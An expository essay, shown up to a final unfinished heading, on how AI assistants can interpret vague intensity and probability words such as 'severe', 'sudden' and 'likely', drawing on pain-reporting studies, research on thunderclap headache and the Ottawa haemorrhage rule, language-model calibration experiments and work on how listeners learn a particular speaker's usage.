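Comparing a pain with the loudness of a horn is less useful to an assistant in the middle of a conversation. Differences in hearing tend to average out between large groups, but Dan may simply be a bit deaf. Headaches are especially awkward because they can make ordinary noise hard to bear, so the horn is no longer a neutral standard. Comparing the pain with a remembered one is more practical. Several of Bjørnholdt and Andersen's patients found it easier to describe their pain by comparing it with stubbing a toe, giving birth or an old back problem. This shows how the new pain ranks among the person's own experiences, but not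 whether it is worse than someone else's, because a stubbed toe doesn't hurt everyone equally either.

### Playing pain down, and doubting it

Patients sometimes misstate their pain on purpose. Of the patients Bosdet and colleagues interviewed, twenty described under-reporting their pain and four described over-reporting it. Twelve of the twenty believed they could tolerate more pain than most people. Others feared that staff would think them soft or a nuisance. One patient claimed to have no pain because it was easier than discussing painkillers that wouldn't help. Those who exaggerated generally wanted to control when the drugs arrived. One explained that moderate pain would have become severe by the time a nurse brought a painkiller.

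The real imbalance is probably smaller than twenty to four, because stoicism is easier to admit than exaggeration, especially on an open ward. But understatement also appears elsewhere. When Bjørnholdt and Andersen telephoned 100 patients a week after surgery, they heard phrases such as "not worth mentioning", which they connect with Danish habits of modesty. Prkachin and Hammal point out that men routinely report less pain than women. This could be because the sexes differ in sensitivity, or because many boys learn that men should put up with pain. An assistant shouldn't lower its estimate of a woman's pain on this evidence, but it has some reason to treat anyone's mild wording as weak reassurance.

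Clinicians often doubt high ratings. Several of the ten whom Bjørnholdt and Andersen interviewed mentioned patients who say "10" while talking and moving without difficulty. The clinicians suspected that these patients understood the scale differently than they did, which is plausible but doesn't mean that the patients are in little pain.

The London patients described the same doubts. One said staff expected a person in severe pain to be crying and barely able to talk, and had raised an eyebrow at a calm answer of "severe". Another copes with pain by doing crosswords and listening to music, and found that staff drew the wrong conclusion. This particularly worried people with long-term pain, who don't always show it. Some patients said staff had written down a score without asking them. Gater and colleagues cite earlier research showing that physicians often underestimate what their patients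 feel.

An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a calm, well-spelled message. A person may write clearly because they are writing between waves of pain, because they have learned to after twenty years of migraines, or because a daughter is typing for them. The assistant can't see the person's face and doesn't know how they usually write when well, so it has even less reason than the London staff to discount "severe".

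People may also have different motives when they describe symptoms to an assistant. The London patients had a reason to exaggerate because staff controlled their painkillers. An assistant can't give out drugs, which removes that reason, but someone who badly wants to hear that it's safe to stay at home has a reason to understate their symptoms and write "it's probably nothing".

### How fast is "sudden"?

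Doctors call a severe headache with a sudden onset a thunderclap headache. It is a warning sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleeding in the scenario that two volunteers put to GPT-4o. Doctors have not agreed on how quickly the pain must build. Rosenberg, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessment and investigation of thunderclap headache* that some studies require the headache to peak within a minute and last at least five minutes, while studies of dangerous causes have tended to allow up to an hour to peak. They favour the one-hour limit when deciding whom to assess. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, describes a thunderclap headache as typically peaking within 1 to 5 minutes.

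These limits partly serve different purposes. A short limit picks out a distinctive kind of headache, and a long one reduces the chance that a doctor will overlook a haemorrhage. A headache that took ten minutes to peak fails the one-minute test, is slower than NICE's typical case, and still needs assessment according to Rosenberg and colleagues. To apply any of these limits, the assistant needs to know about how long the pain took to build, not only that the onset was "sudden".

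Much of the evidence comes from a series of Canadian studies led by Jeffrey Perry, an emergency physician in Ottawa. The studies enrolled alert emergency department patients whose headaches had peaked within an hour. *High risk clinical characteristics for subarachnoid haemorrhage in patients with acute headache* (Perry, Stiell and colleagues, 2010) covered 1,999 patients, of whom 130 had a haemorrhage. Some of the headaches caused by haemorrhage had taken several minutes to peak.

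For 103 of the patients, a second doctor took the history without seeing the first doctor's notes. The two doctors agreed well about vomiting, neck pain and peak pain on a scale from 0 to 10. They agreed poorly about whether this was the worst headache of the patient's life, and their figures for the time to peak correlated poorly. A time to peak can replace the word "sudden", but it may be unreliable. The good agreement about pain scores means that a patient who gave one doctor a 9 tended to give the other a similar number, but we can't infer from it whether two patients who both said 9 felt similar pain.

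*Clinical decision rules to rule out subarachnoid hemorrhage for acute headache* (2013) covered 2,131 patients, 132 of whom had a haemorrhage. It tested a checklist under which a doctor investigates if the patient is 40 or over, has neck pain or stiffness, had a witnessed loss of consciousness, or was exerting themselves when the headache began. The checklist missed two haemorrhages. Adding pain that peaked instantly and difficulty bending the neck caught all 132, but also flagged about 240 more patients who had no haemorrhage. The longer checklist became the Ottawa Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Rule. Under this rule, pain that peaked instantly is enough to justify investigation, and patients whose pain peaked more slowly still need investigation if they have any of the other features.

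The team then tested the rule on 1,153 new patients, 67 of whom had haemorrhages, in *Validation of the Ottawa Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Rule in patients with acute headache* (Perry, Sivilotti and colleagues, 2017). It again caught every haemorrhage. The doctors recorded both a word and a time for the headaches. They marked 56 of the 67 haemorrhage headaches as having "peaked instantly", yet half of the 67 took 30 seconds or longer to peak, and a quarter took at least two minutes. If both figures are right, the doctors must have marked about 20 headaches as instant that took half a minute or more to peak, which suggests that "instantly" is an intensity word even on a doctor's form.

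The headache also peaked instantly in 62% of the other patients. Across the study, about 8% of patients whose headache peaked instantly had a haemorrhage, compared with just under 3% of those whose headache built more slowly. Even the lower risk is far too high to send patients home with a painkiller.

A stricter limit seems to give a stronger clue. Neurology Reviews' *Which Headache Features May Help Identify Subarachnoid Hemorrhage?* (2018) reports a study by Brian Mac Grory and colleagues of 158 patients, 20 of whom had a haemorrhage. The headache peaked within one second in 65% of the haemorrhage group and only 10% of the others. But it peaked more slowly in seven of the 20 patients with a haemorrhage, so an assistant that required a one-second peak would miss them. The study was also small and recruited some of its patients in intensive care. Few people in agony can probably tell one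 second from five, though they may well remember that the pain arrived like a blow.

Another recent study, *Clinical Predictors of Intracranial Pathology in Emergency Department Patients with Non-traumatic Headache* (Serinken, Eken and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,522 patients in Türkiye and recorded whether the onset was sudden and whether this was their worst headache ever. Neither answer distinguished the 20 people with haemorrhages from the rest. The table compares these results with the others. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, so a figure near 1 means that the feature hardly changes the chance of a haemorrhage.

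| What the patient reported | Study | With haemorrhage | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak within one second | Neurology Reviews | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Neck pain or stiffness | Perry and colleagues, 2017 | 75% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Headache "peaked instantly" | Perry and colleagues, 2017 | 84% | 62% | 1.4 |
| "Worst headache of life" | Perry and colleagues, 2017 | 94% | 80% | 1.2 |
| "Worst headache ever" | Serinken and colleagues | 55% | 59% | 0.9 |
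| "Sudden onset" | Serinken and colleagues | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |

It would still be a bad mistake for an assistant to ignore "sudden". Everyone in the Turkish study had a doctor who was worried enough to order a brain scan, and a sudden onset is one of the things that worries doctors. The people without a haemorrhage were therefore often in the study because their headaches were sudden, which hides much of the word's value. The Canadian study also excluded headaches that came on more slowly. An assistant hears from people with every kind of headache, including those that build up over an afternoon at a screen, so a sudden onset should stand out more. Twenty haemorrhages are also too few to settle the matter. The Turkish results are compatible with a sudden onset tripling the odds of haemorrhage or cutting them by more than half.

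The table does support the narrower conclusion that a measured time to peak can be more informative than the word alone. The comparison spans different hospitals and patient mixes, so the gap between 6.5 and 0.9 is surely exaggerated. A pooled analysis by Carpenter and colleagues, which Serinken and colleagues cite, also found "sudden onset" to be a weak clue. It was present in 58% of people with haemorrhages and 50% of those without, a ratio of about 1.2.

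### Finding the fact behind the word

As a working rule, an assistant should find out which facts the decision depends on and treat the word as a clue to them. For a possible haemorrhage, these include how long the headache took to peak, whether the neck hurts or is stiff, whether the person passed out, and what they were doing when it began. The exact degree of pain adds less. In Perry and colleagues' 2017 study, the median peak pain was 10 out of 10 for patients with haemorrhages and 9 for those without.

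When someone calls a symptom "severe", the facts an assistant needs depend on the question. If they ask whether to take another painkiller, the assistant needs to know what they have already taken, whether it worked, and whether they want more relief. If they ask whether they can manage alone overnight, it needs to know whether they can walk to the bathroom and use a phone. Answers about what a person can do are easier to compare between people than a pain rating of 7. The London patients described their pain this way when they talked about losing the thread of a conversation. Such answers are still imperfect, because a stoical person may walk on a leg that would keep someone else in bed.

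When a patient has trouble describing their symptoms, NICE advises clinicians to ask anyone who saw the symptoms begin, but not to delay the referral to do so. An assistant likewise shouldn't delay urgent advice to get a precise answer. If it can learn only that a terrible headache was "sudden", it should assume the headache may have peaked within seconds.

The assistant often won't need to know exactly how long a headache took to peak. Suppose a man of 50 writes that a bad headache came on "quite suddenly" over lunch and that his neck is now stiff. His age and stiff neck each meet a criterion of the Ottawa rule, which emergency doctors use to decide whom to investigate. The assistant should tell him to get emergency care straight away, whether the headache peaked in ten seconds or ten minutes.

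## How current models turn intensity words into numbers

An assistant sometimes has to give advice before it learns what fact a vague word describes, so it relies on the reading of the word that its model learned in training. Researchers measure this default reading by giving a model a word and asking for a number. For probability words, the better models answer much as the average person would. Researchers have tested words such as "slightly" far less, and the one detailed experiment gave odd results.

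### Probability words on their own

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on eleven words, from "impossible" to "certain". The most recent model was GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. Each model gave every word a whole number from 0 to 100 ten times, with no speaker or event specified. The prompt stated that 0 means an event will definitely not happen and 100 means it definitely will, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

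On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at 37%. The numbers also varied more between models for "possible" than for any other word.

The models' numbers for most of the remaining words were somewhat high, and pairs of opposites show roughly how high. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models are around 5 points too high on each. They are about 4 points too high on each of "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 points too high on each of "very likely" and "very unlikely". There was a hint that the models inflate negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones, but this could be chance.

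The size of these errors depends on which human average is used. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* used Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 collection of studies. Andreadis and colleagues' review puts the average for "possible" at 43%, which makes the models 8 points too high instead of 14. Using the review's averages also cuts the models' overestimates for "likely" and "unlikely" by about half.

The human averages also show how readers interpret these words, and speakers seem to mean something more extreme than readers assume. A model that reads "likely" a few points higher than human readers do may therefore be closer to what the speaker meant, but reading "unlikely" higher would move it further away.

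The study then repeated the test and asked each model to explain its number in a few sentences. Each model's answers became more consistent, but the models disagreed more with one another and still gave numbers that were too high for most words. Some explanations showed confusion. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often anyone would type the text of the prompt. Several larger OpenAI models had given nearly the same number for "possible" every time, but their answers varied more once they had to explain them. They may have been switching between the word's two common meanings, though ten answers per model are too few to tell.

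A further experiment checked whether models use words in the same way as they read them. It gave a model a number and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, it asked the same model what number that phrase meant. If a model calls 83% "very likely" and then reads "very likely" as 90%, the error is 7 points. Some error is unavoidable, because there are fewer phrases than numbers. A model whose phrases stand for k evenly spaced values divides the scale into k bands, each 100/k points wide. Even if it always picks the right band and answers with the middle of it, it will miss by a quarter of a band on average:

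smallest possible average error = 25 / k

GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its average error could not have been below about 1.7 points, and it was 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 15, although its vocabulary was almost as large as GPT-5.5's. A model that answered 50 every time would average 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. A low error shows only that a model is consistent. A model that turned 95% into "likely" and "likely" back into 95% would score very well and still misread most people.

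### Why other studies found bigger gaps

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's answers with those of 123 people and found significant differences for 12 of 17 phrases. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 points. Its median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the researchers switched the prompt from English to Chinese.

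USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), a headline carried by the researchers' own university, puts "likely" at 80% for chatbots and 65% for people. The 65% is on the low side, and using the 72% from Andreadis and colleagues' review instead would make the gap about half as large. The researchers made the comparison by giving the models phrases and asking for numbers, so it is better evidence of how GPT-4 interprets a user's "likely" than of how it uses the word itself, which is what the headline describes.

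The paper *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models read words much as people do. It reports that "likely" stands for a 66% chance among people and 0% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For "very likely", the figures are 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o.

Duan and colleagues produced these figures by having models answer exam questions and include phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" in their answers. They then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. They didn't ask GPT-4o what the words mean. A figure of 0% for "likely" therefore means roughly that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used the word on those science questions. On medical questions, the same method gave 99.7% for GPT-3.5's "likely" and less than 1% for its "highly likely", which can't be what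 anyone means by those words.

The fitted numbers are also unreliable. The researchers used 300 questions from each exam, and many phrases must have appeared only a few times. Seven of GPT-4o's other phrases, including "because", got exactly the same figure as "very likely". The numbers may still help flag wrong answers, the method's main purpose, but they provide almost no evidence of how GPT-4o would read "likely" in a user's message.

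A model's own hedges may not correspond to stable numbers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. They averaged GPT-5's confidence for each hedge on one set of questions. Those averages differed from its confidence by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other kinds. This fits Duan and colleagues' results, in which "likely" varied widely from one exam to another. A model's hedging is therefore not a reliable way to learn how it interprets a user's hedges.

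### Words for how much to change something

People also use intensity words when they give an AI system instructions. An agent that can move money or change a schedule has to turn "slightly" into an amount. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten such words in 6,620 runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model controlled how a simulated group of architects divided their working time between three tasks. It had to set a percentage in response to a typical request, such as having the architects spend "slightly" more time on innovation.

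With randomness switched off, the ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50% in every one of their 30 runs. "Moderately" led to a lower answer, 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as a call for restraint. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both led to 70%.

These requests left out how much time innovation was already getting, so "slightly more" had no correct answer. Haiku may choose 50% when it has little information. Tabach did not try a request with no intensity word, which would have shown whether "slightly" had any effect.

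In the other runs, the request stated innovation's current share. When that share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to answers about 40 points higher than the weaker ones did. The difference fell to 5 points at a starting share of 50%, and at 75% all ten words led to the same answer, 80%.

Overall, the starting share accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranking of the answers and the word for 8%. (These figures come from separate tests, so they aren't parts of one total.) The starting share matters partly because an increase from 75% has to end above 75%. But the share could still have risen by 25 points, and "drastically" raised it by only 5, the same as "slightly". If an agent handled a pension this way, a woman with 75% of her savings in stocks would end up with 80% whether she said "slightly" or "drastically". The word mattered much more when the starting share was 25% or less,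 which left plenty of room for an increase. In those cases, the word accounted for 65% of the variation and the starting share for about 13%.

The results were strangest when the starting share was 89%. The weaker words still produced small increases, but the model never changed the share for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", usually on the grounds that the three shares had to add up to 100%. It also treated "dramatically" and "drastically" differently, which few users would expect: "dramatically" produced no change in 29 of 30 runs, while "drastically" raised the share to about 91% in nearly all of its runs.

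It is hard to say how far this departs from ordinary usage, because Tabach chose the order of the words himself and did not test people, who may well treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same. The experiment also covers only one small model and one artificial task. In the test that went from number to phrase and back, Haiku 4.5 did much worse than the larger Claude models, so the larger models might also separate these words better. Still, an agent about to act on "slightly" should tell the user what amount it chose.

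None of these studies tested "severe" or "sudden". A model that interprets "likely" well may not interpret symptom words as well, especially because "severe" has no agreed scale for it to learn.

### When the model doubts what the speaker believes

A user's "likely" expresses what that user believes. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models could keep the speaker's belief separate from their own. They gave ten models and a group of people sentences in which a named person believes that something is, for example, "unlikely", and asked how probable that person thinks it is.

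Some sentences were about things nobody could check, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets. Most of the models interpreted the phrases in these sentences much as people did. Other sentences stated true or false trivia. Whether the trivia is true shouldn't affect estimates of the speaker's confidence, but the six best models rated the same phrase 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The difference reached almost 50 points for "possible". People's interpretations changed far less.

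A small adjustment could be reasonable, since people are usually less sure of false things than of true ones. But the models adjusted much more than people did, and the pattern held for nearly all of them on 400 more science statements.

This could be dangerous when a user has information that the model lacks. Suppose a woman writes that her former partner is "likely" tracking her phone, and the model rates such suspicions as usually mistaken. It might interpret "likely" as about 50% when she means 80%. It might then discount her claim again because it rates tracking as implausible, which would count the same prior twice. The model should first estimate how sure she is and then assess her evidence, which may include seeing him turn up in places she had told nobody about.

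Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* can't fill the gap because it tested words without attaching them to statements. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found a related fault in models of the same period. When a user sincerely stated a false belief, the models often treated it as a mistake to correct and failed to confirm that the user held it.

A more recent study, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 18 openly available models would accept false claims, such as London being the capital of France, worded in 19 styles. Claims containing words like "might" persuaded the models less often than most, and commands to remember the false fact persuaded them more often. Larger models were harder to persuade. The strength of a user's wording therefore affects whether these models accept a claim.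 But the results can't show whether a model interprets the user's confidence correctly, because it could estimate that confidence accurately and still reject the claim.

### Matching the average and reading one person

Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that phrase, on a scale marked in steps of 5. The average person scored 17.6%. Seven of the ten models scored higher, with Google's Gemini the highest at 25.4%. The models scored well because their answers stayed close to the most popular ones, which doesn't mean they read probability words better than people. Someone who always gave the most popular number would get the highest possible score, 27.6%, and so would match a randomly chosen person only a little more than one time in four. The score is harsh because it counts a near miss as a miss, but it shows how much people differ.

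In an invented example, two people each tell an assistant that they will "likely" get a job in another city, and ask whether to sign a lease there now. Signing now saves £2,000 if the job comes through and costs £5,000 if it doesn't, so it pays only if the chance is above about 71%. One person means 55% by "likely" and the other means 90%, but the assistant takes the word to mean 72% for both.

| Whose reading | Chance of getting the job | Average result of signing | Better choice |
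|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 55% | £1,150 loss | Wait |
| Second speaker | 90% | £1,300 gain | Sign |
| Model, for both speakers | 72% | £40 gain | Sign |

The model tells both speakers to sign. If they have judged their own chances correctly, this is bad advice for the first, whose chance is 55%, and good advice for the second, whose chance is 90%. But a test that compares the model's number with the group average would show almost no error, because the model's number is close to that average, 72.5%.

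A standard result in statistics splits the model's error into two parts:

average squared error = (model's answer − group average)² + variance of what individuals mean

The variance is the average squared distance between each person's meaning and the group average. Here both speakers are 17.5 points from the average and the model's reading is 0.5 points from it, so the model's average squared error is 0.5² + 17.5², or 306.5. Nearly all of that comes from the difference between the speakers. The square root gives a typical error of 17.5 points, which would rise only to about 19 if the model had read "likely" as 80%. Training a model to match the human average more closely reduces the first term but not the variance.

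The example exaggerates the problem, because 55% and 90% are the ends of the range containing the middle 90% of answers in Mauboussin and Mauboussin's survey. Most pairs of people would differ less, so the model's distance from the average would matter more.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, asked 19 professional forecasters and 112 users of avalanche forecasts what "likely" means as a number. The forecasters averaged 48% and the users 50%, but individual forecasters' answers ranged from 8% to 64%. A climber who assumed that every forecaster meant 50% would badly misjudge what some of them meant. An assistant that used the general public's figure of 72% would overestimate what even the average forecaster meant.

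Asking a model the same question many times won't recover these differences, because it is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers varied less than people's even when the model chose its words partly at random. In some of Tang and colleagues' tests, the model gave the same number every time it was asked about a given phrase. An assistant that needs the spread of people's meanings should take it from a survey.

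## Learning how one person uses intensity words

A survey can measure how widely people differ in what they mean by "likely", but not what a particular user means by it. To interpret what that user says next, an assistant needs a speaker calibration, an estimate of how that person's words map to magnitudes. Human listeners form such estimates after a couple of dozen examples, provided they can see what the speaker is describing.

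### How listeners learn a speaker's words

In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen (2020) studied this using pictures of a gumball machine. A child asks for either a blue gumball or an orange one, but she can't see inside the machine. An adult who can see inside answers "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". The probability is the share of gumballs in the colour she wants.

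In the first experiment, 420 people divided 100 points between two sentences and "something else" to show what they expected an ordinary adult to say. When 60% of the gumballs were the right colour, "might" and "probably" received about the same number of points on average, but individuals disagreed. One person expected "probably" only above 75%, and another expected it from just above 50%.

The second experiment used the 60% machine to create a cautious speaker and a confident one. Eighty new people each watched 20 video clips. Half of the people saw the cautious speaker, and the other half saw the confident one.

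| Gumballs in the right colour | Cautious speaker | Confident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | – | "might" (5 clips) |
| 60% | "might" (10 clips) | "probably" (10 clips) |
| 90% | "probably" (5 clips) | – |
| 100% | "You'll get" (5 clips) | "You'll get" (5 clips) |

People then predicted what their speaker would say about machines with other mixtures. At 60%, those who had watched the cautious speaker expected "might", and the others expected "probably". Across all the machines, the gap between the two groups was large, at about 1.3 times the typical spread of scores within a group.

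The cautious speaker had also said "might" twice as often as "probably", so people could have learned only that this speaker likes the word. A repeat with another 80 people added clips until each speaker had used both words ten times. The gap shrank to about 0.7 but did not disappear, so people had also learned which probabilities each speaker meant by the words.

An assistant mostly needs to interpret words, and the last experiment tested this with 80 more people. After watching the clips, they heard the speaker say one of the sentences and spread ten coins over nine machines to show which one they thought the speaker was looking at. They inferred higher chances from the cautious speaker's "might" and "probably" than from the confident speaker's. The gap was about 1.3 for "might" and 0.9 for "probably" on the same measure.

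Schuster and Degen then built a model of what the listeners were learning. It starts with what people expect of speakers in general and revises those expectations after each clip, which pairs a word with the probability it described. The revisions can change the threshold above which the speaker will use a word and how much the speaker likes using it. The version in which both could change assigned a far higher probability to people's answers than the versions in which only one or neither could. The evidence is stronger for thresholds than for preferences, though. On a simpler measure, the share of variation in average answers that each version explained, thresholds alone did better in the second experiment (87% against 82%), equally well in the repeat, and worse in the last one (89% against 93%).

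A person's preferences for certain words still matter when an assistant interprets what they write. A woman who dislikes saying "almost certainly" may write "probably" about a 95% chance, even though her threshold for "probably" is the same as most people's.

In the model, watching the clips moved the threshold for "probably" a lot and the threshold for "might" somewhat, but hardly affected words the speaker had not used. This may be because the model treats each word's threshold as independent. Someone who is cautious with "probably" may well be cautious with "likely" too. If so, an assistant could learn about several words at once. Schuster and Degen leave this question open.

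A listener might instead conclude that the cautious speaker is bad at judging gumballs. Cao and Schuster (2025), in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, removed that possibility by placing the speaker, a man in an airport queue, beside a sign that gives the waiting time in minutes. Sixty people heard him describe different waits. Some heard him call 30 minutes "a bit" and others "a while", and each group came to expect the phrase it had heard. The groups also saw different waiting times, which could explain part of the result. This is the closest evidence for words about time such as "sudden", which none of these experiments tested.

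All these speakers were perfectly consistent, and the listeners could always see the true magnitude. An assistant rarely has either advantage.

### Keeping two speakers apart

Listeners do less well when there are two people to learn about. Schuster and Degen, in *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019), showed 104 people a cautious speaker and a confident one. People formed different expectations of the two, but the gap was only 0.49 on the measure that gave 1.3 for a single speaker. In another version, where both speakers had the same habits, it rose to 1.68. (That version came from a programming mistake, so it was not the test that the researchers had planned.)

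These results suggest that people learn about the situation as well as the speaker. If one person at the gumball machine uses "probably" loosely, listeners expect the next person to do the same. Hearing a second speaker with the same habit strengthens that expectation, and hearing one with the opposite habit cancels it out.

The averages also hide big differences between listeners. *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* (Schuster, Mayn and Demberg, 2023) re-analysed the two-speaker data and found that most people had expected much the same from both speakers, while a smaller group had told them apart. In a new experiment, people were better at telling the speakers apart if they did well on a memory test of recalling the latest word in each of several categories. A second experiment with 91 people confirmed the link. Scores for reading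 emotions, reflective thinking and experience with books did not predict who would tell the speakers apart. People also leaned towards the habits of whichever speaker they had heard last.

Software can avoid this weakness by storing each example with the speaker's name. But it has to know who is speaking, and several people may use one account.

### Translating by rank

An assistant can also learn about a person's words by asking the person to rank them. In an experiment at the University of Maryland, 29 students each listed seven probability phrases from their own vocabulary and ranked them from least to most probable. They then used the phrases to describe 100 partly red wheels and 100 real-world events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years.

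The students chose 102 different phrases, 64 of which appeared on only one list. Twenty-five of the other 38 had different ranks on different lists. "Almost certain" ranked from third to sixth out of seven.

A phrase's rank was a better guide to its meaning. The researchers scored how much two students differed in the probabilities they used their phrases for, from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no overlap). Scores averaged between 0.30 and 0.50 for phrases with the same rank, and between 0.54 and 0.88 for phrases one rank apart. The difference in rank also predicted these scores better than either of two measures taken from the students' membership functions.

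An assistant can estimate what a user means by a phrase from its place in her ranking of such phrases. Suppose she ranks hers, from least to most likely, as "no chance", "doubtful", "maybe", "fifty-fifty", "decent chance", "pretty likely" and "definitely". "Decent chance" is fifth out of seven. If the fifth phrase on other people's lists means about 65% on average, the assistant reads her "decent chance" as 65%, even if it has never seen anyone else use those words.

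The experiment probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The students filled seven evenly spaced slots beside a scale marked 0%, 50% and 100%, and the instructions encouraged them to start with phrases for those three points. Phrases at the same rank on different students' lists were therefore likely to mean similar things. Outside the experiment, people also differ in how many phrases they use, so the fifth phrase on a list of seven has no obvious match on a list of four.

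An assistant could estimate what a user means by her phrases by asking her to rank them and give a number for two of them. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses a similar method for radiologists as a group. It ranks the phrases they use, takes probabilities for "less likely" and "most likely" from two radiologists, and fits a curve to those probabilities to estimate the rest.

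Rank works much less well for pain, because the top of the pain scale differs from person to person. It can compare a user's headache with her last one, but not with somebody else's.

### Combining one person's data with everyone's

Suppose a user writes that something is "likely, say 90%". The assistant shouldn't ignore this and keep using the population's average, but it shouldn't assume that she always means 90% either. Partial pooling is a compromise, a weighted average that gives more weight to the person as data accumulate:

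estimate = w × person's average + (1 − w) × population average

w = T / (T + S/n)

T is the variance between people, S is the variance across one person's uses of the word, and n is the number of observations. The weight w is high when people differ a lot, when each person is consistent, or when there are many observations.

In a made-up example, the population average for "likely" is 70%, T is 100 and S is 64. This means people's usual meanings typically differ from the population average by about 10 points, and a single use differs from that person's usual meaning by about 8 points. The user's own average is 90%. After one observation, w = 100 / 164 = 0.61, and the estimate is 0.61 × 90 + 0.39 × 70 = 82.2%. After four observations, w = 100 / 116 = 0.86, and the estimate is 87.2%.

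| Observations | Weight on the person | Estimate for "likely" | Typical error next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 61% | 82.2% | 10.2 points |
| 4 | 86% | 87.2% | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 94% | 88.8% | 8.4 points |

The last column shows how far the estimate will typically be from what such a person means the next time they use the word, calculated as √(T × (1 − w) + S). The first observation reduces this error more than the next nine combined. No amount of data can bring it below 8 points, because the person isn't perfectly consistent.

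A single observation of how someone uses a word can change the advice. In the earlier example about a lease in another city, signing was the better choice if the chance of getting the job was above about 71%. An assistant that read "likely" as 70% would tell this user to wait. After hearing her say "likely, say 90%" once, it would tell her to sign, provided she judges her chances well.

These results depend on how S compares with T. Studies generally find that one person uses a phrase more consistently than different people do, as in this example, but people may be less consistent in ordinary conversation. If T were 64 and S were 100, the estimate would be only 77.8% after one observation and 84.4% after four.

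The weight should also differ from word to word. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) found something similar with a robot that looks for things around the house. Knowing about the resident helped it find objects that people keep in different places, but general habits were good enough for objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same place. Likewise, an assistant has little to gain from learning what a person means by "even chance", on which almost everyone agrees, and more to gain with "possible". The formula allows for this, because a small T makes w small. (The same arithmetic can correct the scores of people who rate AI systems' answers.)

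### What counts as an observation

The n in the formula counts the occasions when the assistant learned both the word and the magnitude. The most useful occasions are those when the speaker gives a number with the word, as in "likely, say 90%". Users sometimes volunteer a number, and an assistant can ask for one. A word paired with a measurement also counts. If a man writes that he has "a slight fever" and then reports 39.4 °C, the assistant has one example of how he uses "slight".

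A later outcome is much weaker evidence of what the speaker meant. If someone says she will "likely" get a job and then gets it, she could have meant 60% or 95%. Each outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, so outcomes vary widely even when the speaker is consistent. For chances of around 70%, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 in proportions, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Replacing 64 with 2,100 in the formula gives a weight of less than 5% after one outcome, and it takes 21 outcomes to reach 50%.

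Outcomes also mix what a person means with how well that person judges. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, matched 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on CT scans, which show more detail, and checked how often the CT report confirmed what a radiologist had called "possible" or "likely". The CT reports generally confirmed findings described with low-certainty words more often than the words implied, and findings called "likely" less often. Individual radiologists had their own patterns, and one favoured "may" where another favoured "likely".

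Wang and colleagues took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists. A radiologist whose "likely" findings are confirmed only half the time may therefore be overconfident, or may use "likely" to mean an even chance. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan needs only the confirmation rate, but an assistant helping someone weigh her own evidence needs to know which explanation is right.

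An assistant cannot learn how a person uses intensity words from the words alone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the dramatic speaker called 63% of headaches "terrible". A blunt speaker would use the word just as often if 75% of their headaches were a 10, 15% were a 7 and 10% were a 4. An assistant that only counted words could not tell someone who exaggerates from someone who is very ill. The earlier inference that "terrible" probably comes from a dramatic speaker worked only because both speakers had the same mix of headaches. Schuster and Degen's listeners would have had the same difficulty if they had not seen the gumball machine.

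Selective reporting makes this worse. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe a memory system for a consumer health assistant. In a pilot, eight of the nine nights with sleep reports were "bad", because people mention sleep when it goes wrong. An assistant might conclude that a user calls every night bad, when she just hadn't mentioned the good ones. Yoon and colleagues now treat unreported days as missing data.

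### What assistants remember

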